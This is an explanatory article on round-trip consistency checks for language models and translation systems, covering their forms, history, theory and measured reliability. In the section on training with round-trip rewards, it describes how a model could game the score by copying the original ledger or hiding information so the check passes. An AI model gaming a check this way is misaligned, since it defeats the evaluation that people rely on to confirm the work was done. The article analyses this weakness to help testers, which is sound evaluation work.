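# Round-trip consistency as a check on whether models did what was asked

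## What is a round-trip check?

A round-trip check is a way to test a language model's work when nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. A model transforms an input, the same model or another one reverses the transformation, and a program compares the result with the original. Researchers use the check to evaluate and train models.

A bookkeeper has a ledger in dollars and asks a model to convert every amount to euros, at 0.90 euros to the dollar. In a new session, the bookkeeper gives the model only the euro ledger and asks it to convert the amounts back at the same rate. A program then compares the two dollar ledgers. If a payment is missing or a date has changed, at least one of the two conversions went wrong. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to make this kind of edit to the accounts of a non-profit called Hack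 Club.

### The parts of the check and the score

The *forward step* is the task under test. It turns the original, $x$, into an *intermediate output*, $y$. In the example, the forward step is the conversion to euros, and the intermediate output is the euro ledger the bookkeeper wanted. The *backward step* turns $y$ into a *reconstruction*, $\hat{x}$. A *similarity function*, $\text{sim}(x, \hat{x})$, then scores how close the reconstruction is to the original, usually from 0 to 1, without anyone inspecting $y$ itself.

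Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different output on each run and a single trip is weak evidence. The *round-trip score* is therefore an average. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, who applied the check to models that write program code, define it as an expected value:

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\text{sim}(x, \hat{x})\big]\Big]$$

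Here $M$ is the forward model, $M^{-1}$ is the backward model, and the sign $\sim$ means "sampled from". To compute the score, draw an intermediate output from the forward model given $x$, draw a reconstruction from the backward model given that output, measure the similarity, and average over all the outputs the two models might have produced. Nobody can run through all of them, so in practice the tester draws $N_f$ intermediate outputs and $N_b$ reconstructions from each, and takes the mean:

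$$\text{score}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b} \sum_{y} \sum_{\hat{x}} \text{sim}(x, \hat{x})$$

By default, Allamanis and colleagues drew three intermediate outputs and one reconstruction from each. Suppose $x$ is a passage of code, and the similarity function gives 1 if the reconstructed code passes the program's unit tests (short programs that check how code behaves) and 0 otherwise. If two of the three reconstructions pass, the passage scores 2/3. The model's score is the average over many passages.

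$M$ and $M^{-1}$ can be the same model with two different prompts, which is the setup Allamanis and colleagues chose. If they are different models, a good one can look bad because it had to work from a poor description produced by the other.

The score depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose one entry in the ledger is 12.15 dollars. At 0.90 euros to the dollar, that is 10.935 euros, which the model correctly rounds to 10.94, and 10.94 euros converts back to 12.16 dollars. The ledger fails under exact match, although the model made no mistake in either direction. This is a *false alarm*, a low score for a forward step that the model carried out as asked. A *false pass* is the opposite, a high score for a forward step that the model did not carry out as asked.

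One way to avoid such accidents is to compare content and ignore differences in wording and format. Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each type of document that breaks the text into its components before comparison. For a recipe, the ingredient list and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it considerably. For code, unit tests serve a similar purpose, since two differently worded functions can both pass them. Without a parser or unit tests, testers fall back on exact match or on measures of overlapping text, and Allamanis and colleagues warn that a weak similarity function can make the results arbitrary.

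### Why do without a reference answer?

To grade the euro ledger directly, someone would first have to prepare a correct version, and do the same for every other document and instruction. That labour limits what benchmarks cover. Allamanis and colleagues point out that people had to write the problem descriptions, solutions and tests for the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and that both consist of introductory exercises. In a round trip the original serves as the answer key, so any existing document or program can become a test item. This let Allamanis and colleagues use code from 77 open-source projects that already had test suites, and let Laban and colleagues cover 52 professional fields, from crystallography to music notation.

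Another, older attraction of the check is that the person running it need not be able to judge the intermediate output. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, needed to translate American military manuals into Vietnamese. They saw the advantage of translating back as being that the evaluator "does not have to understand or speak the target language". The check offers much the same advantage to a manager who cannot read code or a client who has no time to go through four hundred ledger entries.

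A round-trip check requires a reversible task. A model that cuts a report down to one page cannot restore what it cut, however well it chose, so a low score would reflect the task more than the model. The check is also unsuitable for requests with many good answers, such as "make this recipe more appealing", because no instruction can specify how to reverse them.

### Three forms

Round-trip checks differ in what $x$ is, and so in what the program compares at the end.

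| Form | Original ($x$) | Intermediate output ($y$) | Backward step | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A text in its source form | The same content in another language or notation | Translate into the source form | Source against source |
| Instruction recovery | A request | The model's answer | Infer the request from the answer | Request against request |
| Undo | A document | The edited document | Follow an undo instruction | Document against document |

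*Back-translation* can also go between a programming language and a human one. Allamanis and colleagues have a model describe a passage of code in English and then write code from the description. The English description takes the place of the Vietnamese manual, and the check still compares two texts in the source language, here the original code and the new code.

In *instruction recovery*, the original is the request itself. For example, a user might ask for a four-line birthday poem for a colleague who cycles to work. The backward step then infers the request from the poem alone. If the result is "write a short poem about cycling", the birthday is missing, either because the poem never mentioned it or because the backward step overlooked it.

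The euro conversion is an example of the *undo* form. Its backward step involves no guessing, because the tester writes both instructions in advance, and the *undo instruction* is supposed to reverse the edit exactly. In another edit to the Hack Club ledger, the model splits the entries into separate files by expense category, then follows the undo instruction to merge them back into one file in date order. Since each round trip should end where it began, a tester can run several in a row on the same document, which is called a *relay*.

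### Two demands in one request

The bookkeeper who asks for euros wants the amounts converted and everything else left unchanged. A model can do one of these and fail at the other. It might convert every figure correctly but drop a payment, or keep all the payments but swap the dollar signs for euro signs without converting the amounts.

The undo form is good at catching damage to the rest of the document. A payment missing from the euro ledger will normally be missing from the reconstruction too, because the backward step has no other source for it. The undo form is poor at establishing that the conversion took place. A model that changes only the currency signs, and changes them back when told to undo the edit, returns a flawless dollar ledger. Laban and colleagues therefore describe their score as a measure of "content preservation through editing cycles" and do not treat it as a grade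 for any single edit.

In back-translation, the user asks for the language to change and the meaning to stay the same. Comparing the original with the back-translation can expose lost meaning. If "do not open the valve" is translated into Vietnamese and comes back as "open the valve", there was a serious error in one of the translations. But the comparison doesn't show whether the Vietnamese is well written. The psychologist Richard Brislin recognized this problem in 1970. According to Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, Brislin noted that a translator might carry the grammar of the source language over into the translation. A second translator could easily translate such a text back, even though people who speak only the target language could not use it.

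Instruction recovery has roughly the opposite strengths. It tends to catch a failure to make the requested change, because if the model left the ledger in dollars, nobody would infer from the result that the user had wanted euros. It tends to miss unrequested changes, though it might catch large additions because they look like part of what the user asked for. It will probably miss small losses. If one of four hundred payments has disappeared, a backward model given the old and new ledgers may well still answer "convert the amounts to euros", which matches the request perfectly.

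So a tester can't check both halves of the request with one comparison. A tester using the undo form needs separate evidence that the edit happened, and one using instruction recovery needs separate evidence that everything else stayed the same.

### Where the idea came from

Social scientists faced the problem long before there were language models, because they wanted to give the same questionnaire to people who spoke different languages. In back-translation, one bilingual person translates the questionnaire and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Brislin's 1970 article, which made this standard practice, grew out of doctoral work on Guam with students who spoke English and either Korean or one of eight Micronesian languages. Brislin wrote that if the two source-language versions are identical, this would "suggest" that the translation is equivalent to the original.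 Coulthard points out that Brislin chose that verb carefully.

Researchers were using the method before Brislin. In a survey in Laos that Fink described in 1963, nobody was available who could translate from English into Lao, so Fink had the questions translated from English to Thai to Lao and back by the same route, then revised the English where the returned version differed too much. Survey researchers typically treated a mismatch as a reason to talk with the translators, and sometimes to rewrite the original so that it would be easier to translate. Evaluations of language models make the same comparison, but a mismatch lowers the score without any discussion, and the original stays fixed.

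Researchers in this period also turned the comparison into a number, using human judgement as the similarity function. Sinaiko and Brislin divided their aircraft manuals into phrases of eight or nine words and counted errors of meaning in the 9,558 words of back-translated English. They counted one error where "in flight station" had become "while in flight", but accepted "mechanic" for "man" and "carries out" for "performs". They sorted the errors into six types, such as additions, omissions and garbled passages. Two raters working separately on one of the manuals agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88 on the number of errors and 0.94 on their types.

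Machine translation researchers adopted both the procedure and the term "back-translation", which still has two meanings. Some used round trips to judge translation software. Others used back-translation to produce training data, with no comparison at the end. A system translates ordinary text into a second language, and the resulting pair of texts helps train a translator for the reverse direction. Laban and colleagues trace this second use to work by Sennrich and colleagues in 2015.

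Programmers arrived at the same check while solving a different problem. An ordinary software test compares a program's result with a known expected value. In *property-based testing*, a tool generates random inputs, so no one has written down the expected values. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, uses the example of a function that reverses a list. Computing the right answer inside the test would mean writing the same function again and perhaps repeating the same mistake. Instead, the test can reverse the list twice and check that the result matches the original. Hughes adds that this test is weak, because a function that returns the list unchanged also passes.

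Most round-trip properties in software pair two different operations. *Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing* (2023) gives the example of a printer, which turns a data structure into text, and a parser, which should turn that text back into the same structure. Allamanis and colleagues, who name property-based testing as their inspiration, use the example of compressing and then decompressing a file, which must leave it unchanged. Such software is designed to have an exact inverse, but a language model can also make mistakes in the backward step, which is much of why round-trip scores are hard to interpret.

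In image generation, the check became part of training. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, wanted to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, but no pairs of photographs show the same animal as both. They trained one network, $G$, to turn horses into zebras and another, $F$, to turn zebras into horses, and penalised both networks for the difference between the original horse photograph $x$ and the round trip $F(G(x))$. A matching penalty covered round trips that started from a zebra. They called the property of returning to the original image *cycle consistency*, compared it to translating a sentence from English to French and back, and cited Brislin as a forerunner.

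Zhu and colleagues also trained a *discriminator* for each kind of image, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and penalised $G$ whenever its zebras were easy to spot as fakes. The discriminator checked the intermediate output, which the round trip does not. The results got worse when they removed either the round-trip penalty or the discriminator penalty. In terms of the bookkeeper's request, the round trip protected the rest of the picture and the discriminator checked that there was a zebra in it.

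Developers can also use round trips to train language models, often through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score is called the *reward*. A round-trip score can serve as the reward because a program can compute it for any document without a reference answer.

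## What does round-trip agreement prove?

If the reconstruction matches the original, the intermediate output usually contained the details that the similarity function compares, unless the backward model already knew the original or could guess it. Agreement doesn't prove that the forward step made the change the user asked for. For example, a ledger keeps the same information whether a model converts the amounts correctly, converts them at the wrong rate or leaves them alone.

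Suppose the bookkeeper again asks for the ledger in euros, at 0.9 euros to the dollar, and a program checks whether the two dollar ledgers match exactly. The table shows one payment in five possible round trips.

| What the model does | Original (dollars) | Intermediate output (euros) | Reconstruction (dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly both ways | 100 | 90 | 100 | Deserved pass |
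| Uses a rate of 0.8 both ways | 100 | 80 | 100 | False pass |
| Uses 0.8 forward and 0.9 back | 100 | 80 | 88.89 | Error caught |
| Leaves the amount alone both times | 100 | 100 | 100 | False pass |
| Rounds to whole euros, as instructed | 10.40 | 9 | 10.00 | False alarm |

A model that uses 0.8 in both directions gets a perfect score, even though every amount in the bookkeeper's ledger is 11% too low. If it makes the same mistake only on the way out, the program catches it. The score depends on whether the two steps are consistent with each other, and only indirectly on whether either is correct.

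The last row is a larger version of the earlier one-cent false alarm. 10.40 dollars is 9.36 euros, which the model correctly rounds to 9. Rounding changes an amount by at most 0.50 euros, or about 0.56 dollars, so the program could accept differences up to that size, but it would then also accept real errors of fifty cents.

The same problem arises with words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on a round trip from a number between 0 and 100 to a probability word and back to a number. A small vocabulary cannot distinguish a hundred numbers, so some error remains even if a model uses every word consistently. If ten words each covered ten points and the model always converted a word back to the middle of its range, the average error would be 2.5 points. Four of the models did no better than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time.

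### Any reversible mistake can pass

*Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) states formally that if the forward step gives two different originals the same output, no backward step can recover both. For example, Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for "he" and "she", so "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" have the same translation, and a back-translator who sees only that sentence has to guess. A perfect score on many documents is therefore good evidence that the forward step gave them different outputs, but those outputs could have been almost anything.

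Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, show how little. Let $h$ be a forward step that does the task properly and $h'$ a backward step that reverses it. Now pick any reversible change to the output and call it $\Pi$. The forward step does the task and then applies $\Pi$, while the backward step first removes $\Pi$ and then undoes the task:

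$$(h' \circ \Pi^{-1}) \circ (\Pi \circ h) = h' \circ h = \text{Id}$$

Here $\circ$ means "applied after", and $\text{Id}$ is the function that returns its input unchanged. The round trip is perfect whatever $\Pi$ is. With the wrong exchange rate, $\Pi$ multiplies each correct euro amount by 8/9, which turns 90 into 80, and the backward step multiplies by 9/8 before converting back. Copying the ledger also fits the formula, because $\Pi$ then divides by 0.9, which cancels the conversion.

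Ten documents and their ten correct outputs can be paired one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways. All of these pairings are reversible, but only one matches every document with its correct output.

The discriminator in the horse and zebra experiment checks that the output looks like the right kind of animal, but this check alone is too weak to exclude wrong mappings. A large enough network could match the horse photographs to the zebra photographs in any random order and still produce a convincing set of zebras. Zhu and colleagues knew this and added the round-trip penalty to narrow the choice, but Galanti and colleagues point out that a network can meet both requirements and still learn the wrong mapping. For example, a network meant to turn handbags into shoes of a matching style could turn striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes. The shoes can look real, both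 patterns can occur about as often as they should, and every bag still comes back unchanged.

In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) worked out exactly which solutions get a perfect score under both requirements. (CycleGAN is Zhu and colleagues' method.) An *automorphism*, in their terms, is a reversible reshuffling of a collection that leaves every kind of item as common as before. Swapping stripes and checkerboards is one if the two are equally common. Applying an automorphism on the way out and undoing it on the way back turns one perfect solution into another. Conversely, any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism. They also prove that collections that vary continuously, as images do in lighting and the size of objects, have infinitely many automorphisms.

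They also tested whether networks learn the unwanted solutions in practice. They trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, a task for which the natural solution is to change nothing. The network learned to permute the digits, for example by turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2.

Unlike these networks, which had only two sets of pictures to learn from, a language model has the rate in its prompt and has seen currency conversions in training, so there is little reason to expect it to pick a reversible change at random. That is a reason to trust the model before running the check, but the round-trip score can't distinguish using the right rate from using the same wrong rate twice.

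### What would settle which transformation the model applied?

Galanti and colleagues tried to explain why the image methods often work despite the ambiguity. They propose that the intended mapping is usually the simplest one that produces realistic output, and that researchers choose networks too small to learn anything more complicated. They measure a mapping's complexity by the number of layers a network needs to represent it. In a toy example, the task is to map one line segment onto another. Infinitely many mappings spread the points evenly, but a network with two hidden units can represent only the intended one and its mirror image. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) similarly finds that these methods are biased towards what it calls minimal mappings, and adds a constraint that leaves exactly one solution.

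Simplicity is no help to the bookkeeper. Multiplying by 0.8 is as simple as multiplying by 0.9, and copying is simpler than either.

Another option is to penalise a network for altering an image that is already in the target form. Moriakov and colleagues tried this on two kinds of brain scan. Without the penalty, the training loss was nearly the same for the network's outputs and their mirror images, although comparing each with the true scans showed a clear difference. A heavier penalty increased the difference in loss but did not always make the generated scans correspondingly more accurate. The researchers advise against using CycleGAN for critical medical work when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

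Extra information, such as subgroup labels, works better. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) requires the outputs to look right within several labelled subgroups as well as overall. When turning photographs of faces into cartoons, for instance, the women's faces must match the women's cartoons and the men's faces the men's. A reshuffling now has to preserve every subgroup, and an earlier theorem shows that two suitable subgroups can be enough to rule out every translation except the intended one. However, someone has to label all the data.

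*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that one correctly paired example is enough to identify the correct mapping if each feature of the input affects only a limited and distinctive set of features of the output. The paper illustrates this with a bell curve centred on $\mu$. Reflecting every point to the other side, so that $x$ becomes $2\mu - x$, leaves the curve unchanged, so a check on the whole distribution cannot detect the reflection. But the reflection moves every point except $\mu$, so a correct pair drawn at random will expose it with probability one. With noisy real data, the paper finds that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results, even for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

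The bookkeeper can do the same by converting one payment by hand. Knowing that 100 dollars should become 90 euros is enough to catch both the wrong rate and the copied ledger. Provided the model treats every entry alike, checking that one entry shows whether the whole ledger was converted correctly, which no number of round trips could show.

For language, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) relies on plausibility. It assumes a translator works through a text piece by piece, and describes a hypothetical adversary for each paragraph who tries to mistranslate it while keeping the whole text believable. The adversaries can't consult each other. This should be difficult in a long story, but it would be easy in a ledger, where a payment of 80 euros is as believable as one of 90.

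### When do errors surface?

Laban and colleagues give two conditions under which an error in the forward step will show up in the score. First, the backward step must produce different outputs from different inputs, so that a damaged document doesn't lead to the same reconstruction as a sound one. Second, the backward step must not make an error that cancels the first. Using the same wrong rate in both steps would do this, but most mistakes don't cancel so neatly.

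A competent backward model can violate the first condition by correcting errors in its input. Suppose the forward step converts every payment correctly but writes the wrong total. If the backward model adds up the payments again instead of converting the total it was given, the recovered dollar ledger will match the original, even though the bookkeeper's euro ledger still has the wrong total. A backward model that silently corrects a supplier's misspelt name hides an error in the same way.

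Laban and colleagues argue that errors in the forward and backward steps don't systematically cancel, because language models choose their words partly at random. They add that low scores corresponded to real damage when they inspected the documents by hand. The randomness argument is convincing for slips, such as a dropped line or a mistyped figure, because the backward step would need to make the opposite slip, but it is less convincing for mistaken beliefs. Inspecting documents with low scores can't reveal false passes, because those have high scores.

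Using one model for both steps can hide a mistake that the model makes in both directions. If the instruction gives the rate, the model will probably use it. If it says "at the rate for 3 March", the model may rely on memory, and if it gets the rate wrong on the way out, it will probably make the same mistake on the way back. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't correct the model's memory. The same problem arises when the model misunderstands a technical term or misreads an ambiguous instruction.

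Using a second model should help, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap: on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These were exam questions, not round trips, and sharing a wrong answer isn't the same as cancelling an error, but a shared false belief makes cancellation likely.

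Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Learning*, put this into a formula. Dual learning trains two translators together on their round trips. Let $a$ be the chance that the forward translation is right and $b$ the chance that the backward one is. A number $\lambda$ measures how far the two steps tend to be right or wrong together, and it is zero if they are independent. When both are wrong, $\delta$ is the chance that the sentence nevertheless comes back with its original meaning. Then:

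$$P(\text{pass}) = \underbrace{ab + \lambda}_{\text{both right}} + \underbrace{\delta\,[(1-a)(1-b) + \lambda]}_{\text{both wrong, errors cancel}}$$

Suppose each translator is right 80% of the time and half of all double errors cancel. If the steps are independent, 66% of sentences pass. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, 81% pass. The forward translator is still right 80% of the time, so the score rises only because the two translators' errors fall on the same sentences more often. The share of passing sentences with a correct forward translation drops from 97% to 91%.

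Zhao and colleagues disagree with Galanti and colleagues about how much this matters, largely because they differ on whether a model's errors are random or systematic. Zhao and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small. That seems right for random errors, since a second mistranslation could produce any of countless sentences and would rarely restore the original. Their translators also start from correctly paired texts, which the image networks never had. Zhao and colleagues reduce the risk further by translating sentences into a third language before returning to the first, so that errors in three translators would have to cancel. On United Nations documents in English, French and Spanish, this method scored 1.45 points higher than ordinary dual learning on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

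A low score is ambiguous too, because either step may have caused it. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by testing each word problem on many models. A writer model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, a reader model tried to recover the expression, and algebra software checked whether the two expressions were equivalent. They ran all 256 writer-reader pairings of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. If at least one of the 16 readers recovered the expression, they attributed any failures on that problem to the readers that had failed. If none did, they attributed the failures to the writer. By this rule, at least 73.6% of the failures began in the writing step.

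Their results show that the score a model gets on its own problems can hide a large gap between how well it reads and how well it writes. Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, recovered 4.3% of expressions from its own word problems and 64.8% from those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore read problems reasonably well but wrote them very poorly. In the best pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9% of the expressions that GPT-5 had written up, slightly more than the 91.3% GPT-5 recovered itself. This is mild evidence against cancelling errors in this task. If GPT-5 had read its own problems by relying on misunderstandings that Gemini didn't share, Gemini should have done noticeably worse.

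### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer in numbers. Suppose that before running the check, the bookkeeper thinks there is an 80% chance that the model did the conversion as asked. When it did, the round trip passes 90% of the time, and the other 10% are false alarms. Let $w$ be the share of wrong outputs that pass. After a pass, the probability that the model did the task is:

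$$P(\text{done} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times w}$$

| Wrong outputs that pass ($w$) | All outputs that pass | Probability the task was done, after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| 60% | 84% | 0.857 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 92% | 0.783 | 1.000 |

If few wrong outputs pass, a pass is strong evidence. If 60% do, a pass raises the bookkeeper's confidence that the model did the work only from 80% to about 86%. At 90%, right and wrong outputs pass equally often, so the result carries no information. Above 90%, a pass lowers the probability that the model did the work, because wrong outputs pass more often than right ones. If wrong outputs always passed, a failure would prove that the model had done the work. The overall pass rate rises down the table as the check becomes less informative, so a high average score doesn't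 show that the check is good.

The value of $w$ depends on which mistakes the model makes. For example, a ledger with a missing payment will almost never pass the round-trip check, but a copied ledger always will.

A round-trip check can therefore work as a test but fail as a training target. A model not trained on round trips makes its ordinary mistakes, and if most of these are omissions and slips, $w$ is low. Training on the round-trip score rewards any output that passes. In the example, a correct conversion passes 90% of the time and a copy always passes, so copying has the higher average reward even if the model rarely did it at first. Suppose that after training the model converts only 30% of ledgers and copies the rest. Now 97% of ledgers pass, but the probability that the model did the task, given a pass, is 28%, compared with 97.3% in the first row of the table, which uses the same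 comparison program.

Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on their editing tasks could learn to leave the document alone, or to attach a copy of the original for later use. They suggest a combined reward for following the instruction and preserving the content.

### Tasks that lose information, and tasks with many good answers

The more originals a good summary fits, the lower it scores. If five equally likely reports would all lead to the same summary, the best possible backward model will pick the right one a fifth of the time.

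When the task is to delete something, the score can even favor a model that ignored the request. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a ledger without payments under ten dollars. A model that removes them cannot restore them from the shortened ledger, so it fails, while a model that leaves them in passes. A perfect score on this task is therefore suspicious. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *StegoGAN*, where networks turn maps into satellite photographs. Place names on a map have no counterpart in a photograph, so a network can restore them later only by hiding them in the picture.

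Laban and colleagues avoid some losses of information by having the model keep a record. If an edit reorders a document's sections, the model also writes the original order to a separate file, which the backward step uses to restore it. This works because the order of the sections is little information. For a summary, the record would have to contain everything the summary left out, and the backward step would become copying. For much the same reason, they exclude edits that only add to an intact original, since undoing them takes only cropping.

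A tester can also compare only the content that should survive the round trip. For a summary, the tester might list ten facts it should contain and check whether the backward model recovers them. But then someone has to choose those facts for every document, which brings back much of the labour the round trip was supposed to save.

A round-trip check can work even when a task has many good answers. A sentence may have a dozen good French translations, all of which can lead back to the same English meaning. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by grouping sentences that mean the same thing and counting a translation as right if it falls anywhere in the correct group. The check becomes less reliable when a good answer no longer determines the original. If a user asks for a warmer version of a formal letter, the undo instruction might be "make it formal again", but many formal letters would fit,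 and nothing in the warm version shows which was the original. A skilled editor who rewrote the letter thoroughly would probably get a low score, while a model that only changed "Dear Sir" to "Hello" and back would get a perfect one.

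## Does translating a text back show whether the translation was good?

Translating a text back can help show which of several translation systems is best, if the test covers many sentences, compares meaning, and excludes systems that leave words untranslated. It is much less reliable for judging a single sentence. Early tests made the method look worthless, partly because the software they used could translate badly in ways that improved its round-trip results.

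### The case against

Free translation software was available on the web by the early 2000s, and many people tested it by translating a passage into a language they couldn't read and back. Specialists warned against this, but hardly anyone had checked whether they were right. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, asked whether an ordinary user could use the method to find out which system was best and whether a given text was suitable for machine translation.

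To compare systems, Somers took four texts of about 100 sentences each: web pages from two French tourist offices and two passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Each of five free online systems translated three of the texts from French into English and the fourth from English into German, then translated its own output back. Somers compared the forward translation with a human translation, and the round trip with the original, measuring word overlap with BLEU and the F-score in both cases.

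If round trips were a good guide, the forward and round-trip scores would rise and fall together. The correlation coefficient $r$ measures this. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Over the 20 combinations of text and system, $r$ was −0.04 for BLEU and 0.61 for the F-score, which Somers called "nowhere near useful". For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

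The second experiment compared three of these texts with three easier ones: *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, Canadian weather forecasts and entries from a tourist phrase book. The forward scores showed that the easy texts were easier to translate, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. This time $r$ was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score.

Somers attributed this to the software translating word by word when it couldn't analyse a sentence. Translating back the same way restored most of the original words. One sentence about a Russian court case became bad German and came back as English that began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". The English still contained about two thirds of the original words and had a BLEU score of 0.59 out of 1. Round trips also gave false alarms, as when "Select this link to look at our home page"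 became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

Somers concluded that round trips were good for "absolutely nothing", with the one reservation that both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, and that nobody had asked people to rate the translations. Comparing the systems was also hard because some of the five had very similar scores.

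### Copied words

In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) traced much of the earlier failure to copying by statistical translation systems, older software that learns matching words and phrases from translated texts. These systems often copied words they didn't recognise straight into the output. If a system leaves the English word "biotech" in a German sentence, the forward translation is worse, but the word comes back unchanged and counts as a perfect match. A better system that writes "Biotechnologie" may get back "biotechnology", which doesn't match the original.

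To test this, they trained statistical systems to translate between English and three other languages, and ran them twice, once copying unknown words and once dropping them. They then compared forward and round-trip BLEU scores using $r$ and Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on order. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two scores rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

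| Direction | $r$, copying | $r$, no copying | $\tau$, copying | $\tau$, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

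A higher round-trip score went with a worse translation when there was copying, but with a better one when there wasn't. The values of $r$ look almost perfect, but the values of $\tau$ show weaker agreement. For German to English, a $\tau$ of 0.20 means the two scores ordered only about 60% of pairs the same way. Probably a few outliers produced the strong linear correlation, while the order of similar results remained uncertain.

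Neural systems, which have replaced statistical ones, copy fewer words. In a comparison on German and English, the neural system copied about 9% of words, while the statistical one copied 17% to 21%. Most of the words the neural system copied were names that are the same in both languages.

Zhuo and colleagues next tried to predict forward scores from round-trip scores, using five systems and ten language directions from a 2020 news translation competition. When the round trip started in the source language, as an ordinary user's would, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.58, and for English to Chinese it was only 0.19. When it started in the target language, the average was 0.86. A likely reason is that the translation being tested then comes last, so its output is compared with the original text. To test English-to-German translation this way, the tester has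 a German text translated into English and back and compares the two German texts, whereas the usual round trip compares only the English texts.

Copying could still help a bad system win a competition, and training a model on its round-trip score could reward copying. Zhuo and colleagues therefore had every system translate back every other system's output. They tested this in four language directions by adding a copying statistical system to groups of three to five ordinary ones. This cross-check identified the copying system every time, while having each system translate back its own output identified it in a quarter to a half of cases.

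Most of these results show that round-trip scores can predict other automatic scores, such as BLEU against a human translation. This is weaker evidence than showing that round-trip scores predict what readers think of the translation.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, compared round-trip scores with human ratings and changed the similarity function. To measure similarity, they used language models that turn text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. One such measure, BERTScore, uses these numbers to compare two sentences piece by piece.

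In one example, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning is almost unchanged, but the round trip ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by word overlap and 1,033rd by BERTScore.

The measures were tested on systems from a 2019 translation competition, whose output people had already rated. The table gives averages over seven language pairs into English and eight out of English. The last row compares the forward translation with a human translation, so it does not involve a round trip.

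| Measure | Systems, into English ($r$) | Systems, out of English ($r$) | Sentences, into English ($\tau$) | Sentences, out of English ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Round trip, BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Human reference, BLEU | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Comparing meaning made round trips a much better guide to which system people preferred. For single sentences, agreement with people's rankings was still poor. A $\tau$ of 0.12 means that the round-trip score favored the translation people had ranked higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For translation out of English, the figure was about 63%. Ranking single sentences is hard for any automatic measure, and BLEU with a human reference agreed with people only 61% and 68% of the time, respectively.

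Zhuo and colleagues also compared round-trip scores with human ratings of single sentences. The correlation was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. COMET-QE, a model trained to score translations without a reference, reached 0.47 and 0.64. Combining it with the round-trip scores raised the correlations only to 0.48 and 0.67.

Averaging explains much of why round-trip scores work better for comparing systems than for judging single sentences. A single sentence's score depends partly on luck, such as whether the backward translation happens to choose the original word. If that luck is independent from one sentence to the next, averaging over 100 sentences reduces its effect to a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always pushes the score the same way, which is why copying could mislead Somers even over whole texts.

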